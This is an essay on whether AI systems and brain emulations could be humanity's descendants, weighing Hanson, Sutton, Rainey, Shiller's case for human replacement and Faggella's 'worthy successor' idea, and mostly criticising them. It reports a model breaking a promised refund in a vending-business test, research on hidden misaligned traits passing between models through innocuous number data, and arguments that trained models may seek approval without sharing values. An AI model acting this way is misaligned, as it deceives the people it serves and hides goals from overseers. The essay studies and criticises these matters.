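Suppose an emulated couple have a daughter by growing a model of a newborn's brain from a general description of human development. They bring her up in a simulated house, where she learns to talk, breaks things and hates bedtime. Psychological continuity gives her no claim to be human, because she doesn't continue the mind of any earlier person, and she has no DNA. But if the couple survived the operation, her parents were human, and she has the same kind of mind and body as they have now. They are her parents in much the same way as adoptive parents are. Anyone who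 counts the couple as human will find it very hard to exclude their daughter.

If the couple instead ordered a mind of a new design, with no childhood and nothing like fear or affection, its only link to humanity would be that former humans had paid for it. Many kinds of children would be possible between these two, and small steps could lead from one to the other, as they once led from fish to birds. So moving everyone into machines might save every individual alive at the time without ensuring that their great-grandchildren were human.

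### Hanson's emulated workers

Hanson thinks a society of emulations would still keep much more of us than a society of other software would. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he compares trying to influence the distant future to splashing in a river to affect someone miles downstream, since most splashes vanish. He argues that having descendants has been the most reliable way in the history of life to have a lasting influence, because the world adjusts to whatever fills it, which makes room for more of the same.

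Emulations resemble descendants in that each comes from a particular person, remembers a past, and can have friends, lovers and bosses. Their psychology would stay close to the human range, so they could take over existing jobs and live under existing laws. Hanson's best guess is that a society of ordinary robots would instead be organised like our largest software systems. He thinks that even if ordinary robots later displaced the emulations, the change would be gentler, because engineers would by then have learned to build parts of emulated brains into robots.

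The argument is plausible about institutions and human nature, but much less so about humanity as a whole. Hanson predicts trillions of emulations, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand clever, conscientious and productive people, an average of more than a billion copies each. Many copies would do one short task and then end, and wages would fall almost to what it costs to keep an emulation running. Ordinary humans would live elsewhere off their investments, if the emulations left them in peace. The typical citizen would be far more like us than ordinary software is, but almost no family alive today would have a member among the workers.

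Hanson's case also depends on emulations coming first. He expected them within roughly a century. He thought ordinary robots would need two to four centuries to take over almost all jobs, based on how little progress experts had seen in their own fields. AI has advanced much faster since then.

### From fruit flies to people

Emulation research has also advanced, but it started much further behind. To map a brain's wiring, researchers chemically preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete maps at this level exist only for small animals, such as a tiny worm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked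 only 104 of its neurons. A map of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes (2 trillion gigabytes).

The wiring is only part of what an emulation needs. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron, and nobody can reliably work out how a neuron behaves from its shape and connections.

In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and published a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head and extending its proboscis to eat. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) separates what researchers had measured from what they had assumed. The wiring came from a map of 139,255 neurons in a real fly. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues made that map runnable on a computer by giving every neuron the same simple equation and setting the strength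 of each connection by its number of synapses. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the proboscis. Experiments on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others. Eon's own contribution was to link such a model to a virtual body, but the company had not released that part, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon also planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

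According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, another burst of excitement followed in September after the release of a map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Programmers soon used it to play Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says nobody has uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber program was trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what the fly was supposed to see. The map also lacks the exact strength and delay of each connection, so people building models from it have to guess or fit those values.

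The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly, however. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and more than $7 billion, most of it to pay people to check the tracing. It argues that better microscopy, coloured protein labels and AI tracing could cut this to five years and $100 million, and it expects the first emulated human within the next few decades. That is possible, but a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, and a cheaper map would still not show how each neuron behaves. Meanwhile, companies are building increasingly capable machines without scanning human brains.

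## AI systems trained on human writing

Those companies use human writing instead. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a very large set of random numbers, which its makers adjust until it can plausibly continue almost any text. The model learns from the writing of a large part of the literate world, including manuals, love letters and quarrels, whereas an emulation would contain one person's memories. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher at a major AI company who thought it would be all right if humans did not survive. He said the AIs had been trained on human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

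He could be right about today's models and wrong about the ones that come after them, which may learn much less from people.

### What the machines take from people

Engineers usually train a language model in three stages. In the first, it learns to predict human text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The program then looks up the token that the author really wrote and calculates a penalty,

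penalty = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. A token to which it gave an even chance costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave a chance of one in eight costs 3 bits. After each batch of text, the program slightly changes the model's numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns far more than spelling. To predict the last line of a proof, it helps to follow the proof, and to predict the end of a widow's letter, it helps to know something about grief.

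A model with only this training may continue a question with five more questions, because people write lists of questions too. So in the second stage it learns from human judgements. People read two answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to score answers so that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that A should win about 88% of the time. Engineers then train the first model to write answers that score well. Some companies now let a model do much of the judging by principles that people wrote.

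The third stage is trial and reward. The model attempts a mathematical problem or a programming task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. People choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, but they don't show the model how to do them. Training rewards any method that passes the check, including one that no human has thought of.

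Moravec expected robots to pick up human culture by watching people work. Language models got much of it from written text, mostly in the first stage of training. A model can explain how to set a broken leg because doctors wrote down how to do it, which is continuity of knowledge in a fairly ordinary sense. The second stage passes on some human preferences about answers. The third passes on the least, and companies have greatly expanded it.

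### Hanson's case for literal descent

Hanson claims that ordinary AI systems would be our kin, as well as emulations, which would be copies of particular people. In his 2023 Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he says that evolution gave us both a deep fear of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us and instincts to support our descendants, even those who differ greatly from us. He thinks people who fear future AIs are applying the wrong instinct, because those AIs will be "literally our descendants", and fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

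His argument depends on a wide definition of "genes", as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. He says these parts were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but in humans most of them have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. We want AIs that can share our world, so we are giving them tendencies to express and value such "genes" as laughter, friendship, law and liberty. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these on. He concludes that AIs will carry your "genes" into the future, as descendants do.

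Hanson defends the word in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he argues, some things tend to cause similar things that have the same tendency, and selection favours that tendency. The later things are descendants of the earlier ones, and reproduction through DNA is only a special case. He accepts some odd consequences of this:

- If you kick pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, the second lot are technically your descendants. They share few features with you, though, and friction soon ends the line.
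- A computer virus that you write and release starts a lineage too. It will probably die out quickly, but it may last longer if its copies can vary.
- If you write a novel and it influences other authors, both they and their novels are your descendants. Novels depend on humans to reproduce far more than humans depend on novels.

He thinks some descendants deserve more support than others, namely those that inherit more of your features, need your help more, do less harm to your other descendants and can reproduce in a wider range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do very well by this standard, since AIs are already inheriting almost everything they can from our culture.

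However, if pebbles count as descendants, calling AIs descendants doesn't settle how to treat them. The argument then depends on Hanson's standard for which descendants deserve support, which considers harm to other descendants. Human grandchildren are descendants by any definition, so if AIs threatened them, Hanson's standard would count against the AIs.

Hanson says we can't be rivals of machines that don't exist yet. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban people from leaving Earth in case settlers in space eventually dominate those who stay. But a girl born this year may well live alongside machines as capable as people, and parents who worry about what those machines will do to her are not favouring their own generation over later ones.

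### Descendants on which lineage?

One reader of Hanson's post objected that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word so broadly. To them, a gene is almost always a stretch of DNA, and a descendant is an offspring or an offspring's offspring. Hanson had anticipated this objection and says he is using a technical term of the general theory literally. Both usages are consistent, so this dispute alone settles little.

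*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) makes a better objection, because it accepts that culture is inherited and that machines will inherit ours. It points out that a person carries many separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, and asks which of them Hanson means. It adds that, by his definition, the gut bacteria you excrete would also be your descendants. Machines would continue the cultural line and could end the genetic one. If instincts that evolved to protect our genes make us resist the machines, that is competition between the two lines rather than an evolutionary mistake.

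Hanson's claim about what selection favours is also doubtful. Suppose a gene leads people to spend their savings on AI systems instead of on raising children. The AIs don't carry the gene, so it becomes rarer in each generation however well the AIs do. Selection would likewise not favour animals that gave up breeding to raise infants picked at random from the population. An *idea* that led people to support AIs could spread, if the AIs learned it and taught it to others. But Hanson was criticising our evolved instincts, and the success of an idea doesn't show that those instincts have misfired.

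Even if selection did favour supporting AIs, we could still ask why anyone should care. Another of Hanson's readers argued that biology and tradition have led many people to want human descendants, and that calling machines human descendants doesn't make people want them. Selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, but a couple who stop at two have done nothing wrong. Hanson replies that few moral theorists would defend a raw fear of "the other" either. That is a fair answer to people who object to AIs only because they are strange, but many critics want their own families to go on.

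### Whose writing it was

If machines descend from us through culture, they descend from some of us much more than others. A novelist who wrote forty books in English has contributed far more to their training data than a farmer who spoke Quechua and never learned to write.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of politically moderate people with lower incomes. Models also trained on human judgements gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. None of the models represented people over 65 well.

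Language models' answers also resemble those of people in some countries more than others. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave OpenAI's models questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the models' answers resembled its people's, with a correlation of −0.70. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that five OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, all answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they asked the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country would, the answers moved closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases.

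Companies have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may lean differently. Regardless, the last result shows that the older models contained a good deal of information about how people elsewhere would answer, although they did not answer that way by default.

Hanson comes closest to discussing unequal descent in an aside, where he allows that some hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to it than other people's. By the same reasoning, the farmer's family could reasonably object to machines that preserve other people's culture and almost none of their own. If a single family repopulated the Earth after a plague, its members would all be human, but they would not be everyone's descendants.

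A partial defence is that culture mixes, as family lines do, and probably faster. Biological families mix by marriage, and over enough generations their members become ancestors of very many people. A recipe or tune that began with the farmer's great-grandmother might likewise have reached the models through someone else's cookbook or song, though without her name, as with most of what we inherit.

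### Sutton's machines that learn for themselves

Richard Sutton also thinks we may call AIs our offspring, but he expects them to inherit much less. He received a Turing Award for pioneering reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented with it, is inevitable. He argues that no government or organisation can impose a single view on humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

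The last of these is the least certain, because it assumes that intelligence leads to power whatever anyone else does. Even if all four are right, they imply only that successors will come, not that those successors will be related to us. Sutton thinks we decide whether to see them as related. We can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say they are not us and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about is a choice.

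Our kinship with machines trained on human writing is only partly a choice, because their knowledge came from us whether or not we take pride in them. Patel did not find kinship reassuring. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be like them.

Sutton believes that today's language models are a mistaken route to intelligence. He thinks they learn to mimic people who understand the world without understanding it themselves. An intelligent agent, he says, has a goal, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. He points out that babies wave their arms and move their eyes without any examples to copy, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He calls language "a small veneer" on what we share with other animals.

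Patel answered that someone in the Arctic, for example, can't work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely. People accumulated that skill over many generations, and a young hunter has to begin by imitating older ones. Sutton agreed, but said that such imitation was a small addition to trial and error. This seems to understate the importance of imitation, since squirrels also learn by trial and error but don't build boats.

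Sutton has a stronger argument from the history of AI, which he calls the bitter lesson. Methods that rely on human knowledge tend to do well at first and then lose to methods that rely on computing power and experience. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was first trained on human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules, trained by playing against itself and became stronger. Sutton's prediction has not come true yet, because the most capable systems today are still trained the way Patel defended, first on human text and then with a great deal of trial and reward.

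If machines learned from their own experience instead of human writing, very little continuity of knowledge might remain. AlphaZero found many chess openings that people had played for centuries, but it did not inherit them, because it had never seen a human game. A machine that worked out Euclid's theorems from scratch would resemble Euclid without being descended from him, just as the alien duplicate resembles us without being descended from us. And it could never learn Euclid's name, or what the farmer sang to her children, from its own experience.

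People would still have shaped such machines by designing the first of them, choosing their early goals and making the roads, contracts and chess sets in the world they learned from. Sutton thinks the universe is moving from an age of replicators, such as plants and people, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of designed beings that go on to design others. Designing such machines would give engineers a reason for pride, but it weakens the claim that the machines are our children, because parents don't design their children in this sense.

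### What one model passes to the next

Sutton also expects machines to inherit from each other. Every human child has to learn about the world from scratch, but one AI could learn about it once and later ones could start as copies. He thinks this would save far more effort than learning from people. But he warns that absorbing what another copy had learned would be dangerous, because it might contain hidden goals.

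A model can already inherit a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed the model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it produce thousands of lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not plain numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned owls. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

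Worse traits can spread the same way. The team took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure computer code, had it write numbers, and deleted those with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of well-behaved models did so less than 1% of the time.

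The effect appeared when teacher and student had started from the same weights, and it mostly failed between unrelated models. A simplified version of the team's proof shows why. Suppose that a small change d to the starting weights made the teacher love owls. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, so that the teacher's outputs on the number task shifted by Jd. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one small step towards copying those outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, we multiply the two together:

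d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change and usually moves some way in the same direction. If the student started from different weights, its table would be different and the guarantee would no longer hold. The proof covers only one small step, but the experiments show that the effect can persist through much longer training.

This inheritance is much closer to heredity than to teaching. An unrelated model might learn nothing about owls from the same numbers, because the numbers have no meaning connected to owls. The transmission depends on a shared starting point, whereas human culture relies on shared meaning. So models can be related to each other in something like the way blood relatives are, but humans aren't related to them in this way.

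Other researchers have studied whether human knowledge would last through many generations of models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. The text got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round.

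When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first, and even a model that perfectly reproduced the frequencies in its training data would lose some of it. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains a certain old joke, and that each model trains only on 10,000 documents written by the previous model. The chance that none of them contains the joke is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, no later model can learn it. Small islands lose surnames in much the same way, when the last people with those names have no children.

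These results led to many predictions that AI would poison itself as its output filled the internet. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) corrected them in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Earlier experiments had mostly thrown away the old data in each round, but in practice new text joins the old. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error is multiplied by only

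1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations the error would be 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. Experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the team kept the old data.

Machines that outlived us could keep human knowledge for a very long time if they preserved our writing and kept learning from it. If each generation of machines learned only from the one before, jokes would probably be lost early, along with languages that few people ever wrote down.

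### When a machine could have a lineage

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) asks a stricter question than Hanson does, namely when humans and AI could together become a new unit of evolution, as single cells once became parts of animals. Such a unit would have to vary and reproduce as a whole, and pass its traits to its offspring. He calls the change "autogenic" because one partner would come from within the other's lineage.

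Rainey describes three routes. In the first, AI systems influence human evolution but do not reproduce. He puts current language models here and describes them as showing "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, much as Lamarck thought animals passed on traits they acquired in life. In the second, AIs reproduce and evolve on their own, then form partnerships with humans. In the third, parents pass AI to their children. Each child might receive a system derived from those its parents used, and the pair of child and machine would then descend from earlier pairs.

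Rainey thinks the third route is the clearest candidate. It requires a dependable rule about who inherits which system, but no change to anyone's DNA. A family's machine might hold a record of the family's jokes and illnesses over three generations. People who worry that machines will replace their grandchildren may find this future more comfortable because it still includes their grandchildren.

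However, Rainey warns that the partner that starts such a union may not end up in charge. The cells of animals and plants come from a merger between two ancient microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Humans could end up like the mitochondria, needed but subordinate, even though we created AI.

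Hanson's definition requires only that one thing cause another to resemble it, while Rainey, in a paper he calls speculative, requires reproduction with reliable inheritance. By Rainey's standard, today's models are not yet a lineage of their own, nor do they form one with people. A reader's comment on Hanson (2025), *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, gives another reason for doubt. It quotes Maarten Boudry, who regards AI systems as domesticated because humans still decide which ones are made and released, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies.

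### Knowing what people value

Hanson's list of "genes" includes love, friendship and liberty, and he says that AIs will express and *value* them. Training on text is a good reason to expect AIs to know about these things, but knowing about them is different from valuing them. To predict human writing well, a model has to continue a con artist's letters as convincingly as a nurse's. This requires information about what both people want, but the model doesn't have to share either person's goals.

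Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, described a small example in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (February 2026). The company put the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired item, the model promised to pay, as a decent shopkeeper would, but then decided not to, on the grounds that every dollar counted.

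The customer was simulated too, and the model may have worked that out. The instruction also encouraged ruthlessness, and many human shopkeepers have behaved worse with less prompting. The example shows that knowing the right thing to say did not ensure that the model would act on it, but it doesn't show that the model had no decent values.

The second stage of training is supposed to close this gap, and it has made models far more polite and helpful than raw text predictors. But it rewards answers that people approve of, and a machine could learn to win approval without caring about what the approval was for. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training cannot reliably make it care. In Hanson's paraphrase, natural selection shaped humans to eat well and have children, but humans came to like artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception. They argue that AIs trained to please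 us would likewise come to want strange things that nobody could predict.

Hanson objects that, by this argument, any descendants who changed through selection or training would become just as alien. He thinks a mind's past training is probably some evidence of what it will want later. He also suggests that people might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the behavior they like. In *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that descendants have always changed their values, often against their ancestors' wishes, and eventually win most conflicts with those ancestors.

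Hanson is right that our great-great-grandchildren will probably reject some things we hold dear, but human values do not depend on culture alone. Children everywhere are born hungry and helpless, get attached to whoever looks after them and later fall in love, all without being taught. Each generation inherits these traits through DNA, which is why a father today can want much the same things for his daughter as a Neolithic farmer did. AIs get their values only from training. Hanson sees much less difference between the two, because he thinks culture makes humans very pliable too. His view is harder to accept because no culture has ever produced a people who were indifferent to their own children.

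Cultures have also depended on their human carriers staying alive. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and better herds would appear, and a terrible famine followed. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* compares such ideas to viruses. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly stops spreading, unless it lives mainly in another species and only sometimes infects the one it kills. Ideas can now pass from one AI to another without a human in between, so a custom could survive even if it was disastrous for people.

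## Proposals to replace humans with better-off machines

Hanson hopes that people will fear AI less once they see it as their descendant. The philosopher Derek Shiller's argument for making way for machines does not depend on whether they inherit anything from us. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that once machines can have much better lives than people, our species should arrange its own extinction and leave them the Earth's resources. Shiller calls this the good and decent thing to do.

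### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, so that machines could fall in love, enjoy a mathematical proof and write novels full of self-doubt. He also assumes that leaving out our worst traits will be fairly easy. Evolution shaped us to survive, whether or not we were happy, so we grow old and ill, want things we cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Designers could instead make creatures who were kind, wise and permanently healthy.

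With those assumptions in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. If we can make future generations much better off, and it costs us comparatively little, we should do so, even if that changes who will exist.
2. We will be able to create machines whose lives are much better than human lives and take fewer resources to sustain.
3. Resources are finite, so whatever humans use is not available to the machines.
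4. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so replacement would cost us fairly little.
5. Therefore we should let humanity die out and give the resources to the machines.

Shiller defends premise 1 by starting from the widely shared belief that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate. This wrong is hard to explain, because a different energy policy would change who met whom, and so which children were born. The people living in the ruined climate would never have existed without our policy, so if their lives are worth living, it has not made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Shiller infers that a duty not to lower future well-being can only be a duty not to choose a worse-off population over a better-off one. But then it seems arbitrary to say that we must avoid the worse population but have no reason to bring about the better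 one. He adds that nearly every large policy does some distant harm, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

Shiller also borrows a principle from Julian Savulescu, who argued that parents able to choose between possible children should pick the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends this to a choice between a human child and an artificial one. He thinks it makes no moral difference that the artificial child is made of silicon and nobody gave birth to it.

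A made-up example shows how premises 2 and 3 work together. Suppose a valley supports 1,000 people whose lives rate 6 out of 10, and the same land and energy could support 5,000 machines whose lives rate 9. Replacing the people would raise total well-being from 6,000 to 45,000. Shiller assumes that machines would be happier than us and need fewer resources, but he does not commit himself to adding up well-being as this example does.

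### Dying out by choice

Shiller rules out force and mass suicide. He says each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and that the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their machine offspring. He also leaves room for a right to have human children. If every couple had one child, a population of 8 billion would fall to a single person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

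But not everyone would agree to stop having children. The Amish of North America number about 400,000, and their population has recently doubled about every 20 years. If everyone else died out and the Amish kept growing at that rate, there would be 13 billion of them in 300 years. They could not grow that fast for so long, but any community that wants large families could undo a voluntary extinction. The replacement Shiller proposes could happen without force only if practically everyone came to want it.

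Premise 4 is also doubtful for the people who do agree. Many couples want children more than anything, and going without them would be an enormous loss unless the couple could love an artificial child as their own. Some might, since adoptive parents love children who aren't genetically theirs, though those children are human.

Shiller calls the machines our progeny, but his argument would be just as strong if they were not. Suppose a capsule from another star landed here, carrying spores that would grow into creatures far happier than us, and these creatures would need our farmland. Premise 1 does not specify whose future generations it covers, so if it requires us to give way to the machines, it also requires us to give way to these creatures. Few people would feel such a duty. In the climate example, both possible populations are human, and we may accept a duty to them because we are thinking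 of our grandchildren, whoever they turn out to be. If so, the example does not support a duty to bring about the best-off beings, whatever their kind.

In a footnote, Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, not only humans, and devote the resources to artificial creatures. Doing so would also end the suffering of wild animals.

### Shiller's replies to objections

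Some people think that human flaws make life worth living because they give us obstacles to overcome. Shiller agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we had exactly the right number of them. We don't consider ourselves lucky to be prone to cancer, and we don't teach our children to waste money so that they'll value solvency more later. If some flaws are valuable, designers can include them, and could even build machines that look for love and mostly fail to find it.

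Others would rather cure humans than replace them. Shiller answers that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that our traits depend on complex interactions between genes and environment, so building new beings will probably be easier. Even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland. This reply depends on a forecast, which could be wrong, about how hard it will be to improve humans and to build machines.

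Another objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks machines could vary much more than people, who have similar bodies and goals. He also doubts that it is fair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. If the human species has value in itself, he would keep a token number of humans in small communities. In the imaginary valley, reserving 1% of the resources for ten people would lower the total by less than 1%, from 45,000 to 44,610.

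Shiller grants that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious, but says this doubt does not affect the moral question, because science might one day remove it.

The decision depends heavily on how sure we would have to be that the machines were conscious. Someone who wanted only the highest expected total would replace the people in the valley as soon as the chance of this passed 6,000/45,000, or about 13%. Most people would refuse that gamble, since there would still be an 87% chance of leaving nobody in the valley who could feel anything. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues similarly against moving one's mind into a computer. If computers cannot be conscious, the move is death, and if they can, someone who declines it still has a good and perhaps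 medically improved human life.

People have also proposed replacing humanity on grounds other than well-being. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* proposes a *Homo sapiens* 2.0 because of human wickedness. It attributes much of our abuse and discrimination to evolved psychology, and argues that education probably couldn't cure it without draconian measures. This argument relies on concern for the victims of human cruelty. Most of them are human, so it would be strange to protect them by ensuring that no humans remained.

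### Faggella's worthy successor

Shiller wrote for other philosophers, but Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has taken a similar idea to the people who build AI. He wants the moral aim of advanced AI to be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In June 2025, about 100 guests attended a symposium on the idea at a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to a press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella said the event was about a "posthuman transition", not AI that serves forever as our tool.

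The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a second symposium in New York that September and described it in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thought that if machines could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss we cannot imagine, we should let them. He did not want to tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

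In his essays, Faggella says a worthy successor should be conscious and should keep developing new powers and new forms of value. He calls the second trait autopoiesis, a term from biology for self-creation. Neither trait requires a link to humanity. The astronomer Martin Rees sets a similar condition in the title of his interview on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Faggella also discussed the traits of a worthy successor with Robert Wright in an interview for the NonZero Newsletter (2026).

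Faggella's test is whether *you* would gladly prefer the machine, and people are likely to answer differently. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the New York meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and no successor would satisfy him. A very persuasive machine might also make people glad to hand over to it even if it were neither conscious nor wise. Nobody yet has a reliable way to find out whether a machine meets the first criterion for a successor.

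It is unclear how many people agree with Faggella. Samuel reports that the New York attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy, but not everyone there agreed with him. Carson attended and disagreed, and Faggella told Carson that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. A larger movement, effective accelerationism, has popularized related ideas since 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants to develop AI as fast as possible and writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen has named its thinkers among his patron saints.

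Even a small following could matter, because few people know how to build the most advanced AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whose interview Qureshi summarises, finds it troubling that prominent figures in the field cannot agree that humans should stay in control. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, David A. Price called those who don't mind being replaced "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay.

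### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued to Elon Musk that we should let digital minds take over, and accused him of being a speciesist. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument at a party, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page objected to treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon. Samuel dates the exchange to 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013 and reports Musk's answer that he was pro-human.

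Musk has since sounded more like Page. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. The post did not say what should happen to humans afterwards, but Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took it to mean that machines should replace us.

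The word "speciesism" comes from arguments about animals. Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. A speciesist gives more weight to the interests of his own species, as a racist does to those of his own race. If a pig and a baby suffer equally, Singer thinks discounting the pig's pain because of its species is as unjustified as discounting a person's pain because of her skin colour. If someone replies that humans are more intelligent, he points out that some humans, including babies, are less intelligent than some animals, so anyone who protects those humans but not the animals is relying on species rather than intelligence.

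Singer's argument would apply to a machine that could suffer, and Page was right that being made of silicon is a poor reason to ignore someone's pain. But giving equal consideration to beings that exist does not imply a duty to create them, let alone a duty to let them replace us. Someone who regards Danes and Norwegians as equals doesn't have to agree that Norwegians should stop having children so that happier Danes can replace them. Musk could have given machines' interests full weight and still wanted humanity to continue.

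### Williams's human prejudice

Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, thought the comparison with racism failed even for animals. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death, he pointed out that racists usually look for reasons beyond race, such as that the people they despise are lazy or stupid, and that these claims turn out to be false or irrelevant. But when someone explains that they pulled a stranger from a river because there was a human being in the water, nobody expects a further reason. Williams thought we may care especially about each other without first proving our importance to an impartial judge, though he did not think this made cruelty to animals acceptable. He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which things matter, so our concerns can only be human ones.

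This is a good answer to Faggella's wish to ask cosmic questions, but less effective against Shiller, who appeals to an ordinary human concern for those who come after us.

Williams ends with an example very close to Shiller's proposal. Benevolent, far-sighted aliens study us and conclude that this part of the universe will never be better until they remove us. Williams thought that if a human being agreed with them, we should ask which side he was on. Singer replied in 2009 that people have always asked this question in wars and racial conflicts to make doubters look like traitors. He is right that the question is not an argument. But the aliens plan to attack people who have done them no harm, and people may defend themselves without first showing that they would score higher than their attackers. In Shiller's proposal, the machines attack nobody and humans choose extinction themselves,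 so human solidarity may have no enemy to resist.

Human solidarity can also explain only why humans are entitled to prefer humans. If the aliens are equally entitled to prefer aliens, Williams has shown that both sides are permitted to fight, not that humans ought to win. Many parents would accept the same about families, since they put their own children first without expecting the neighbours to favour those children too.

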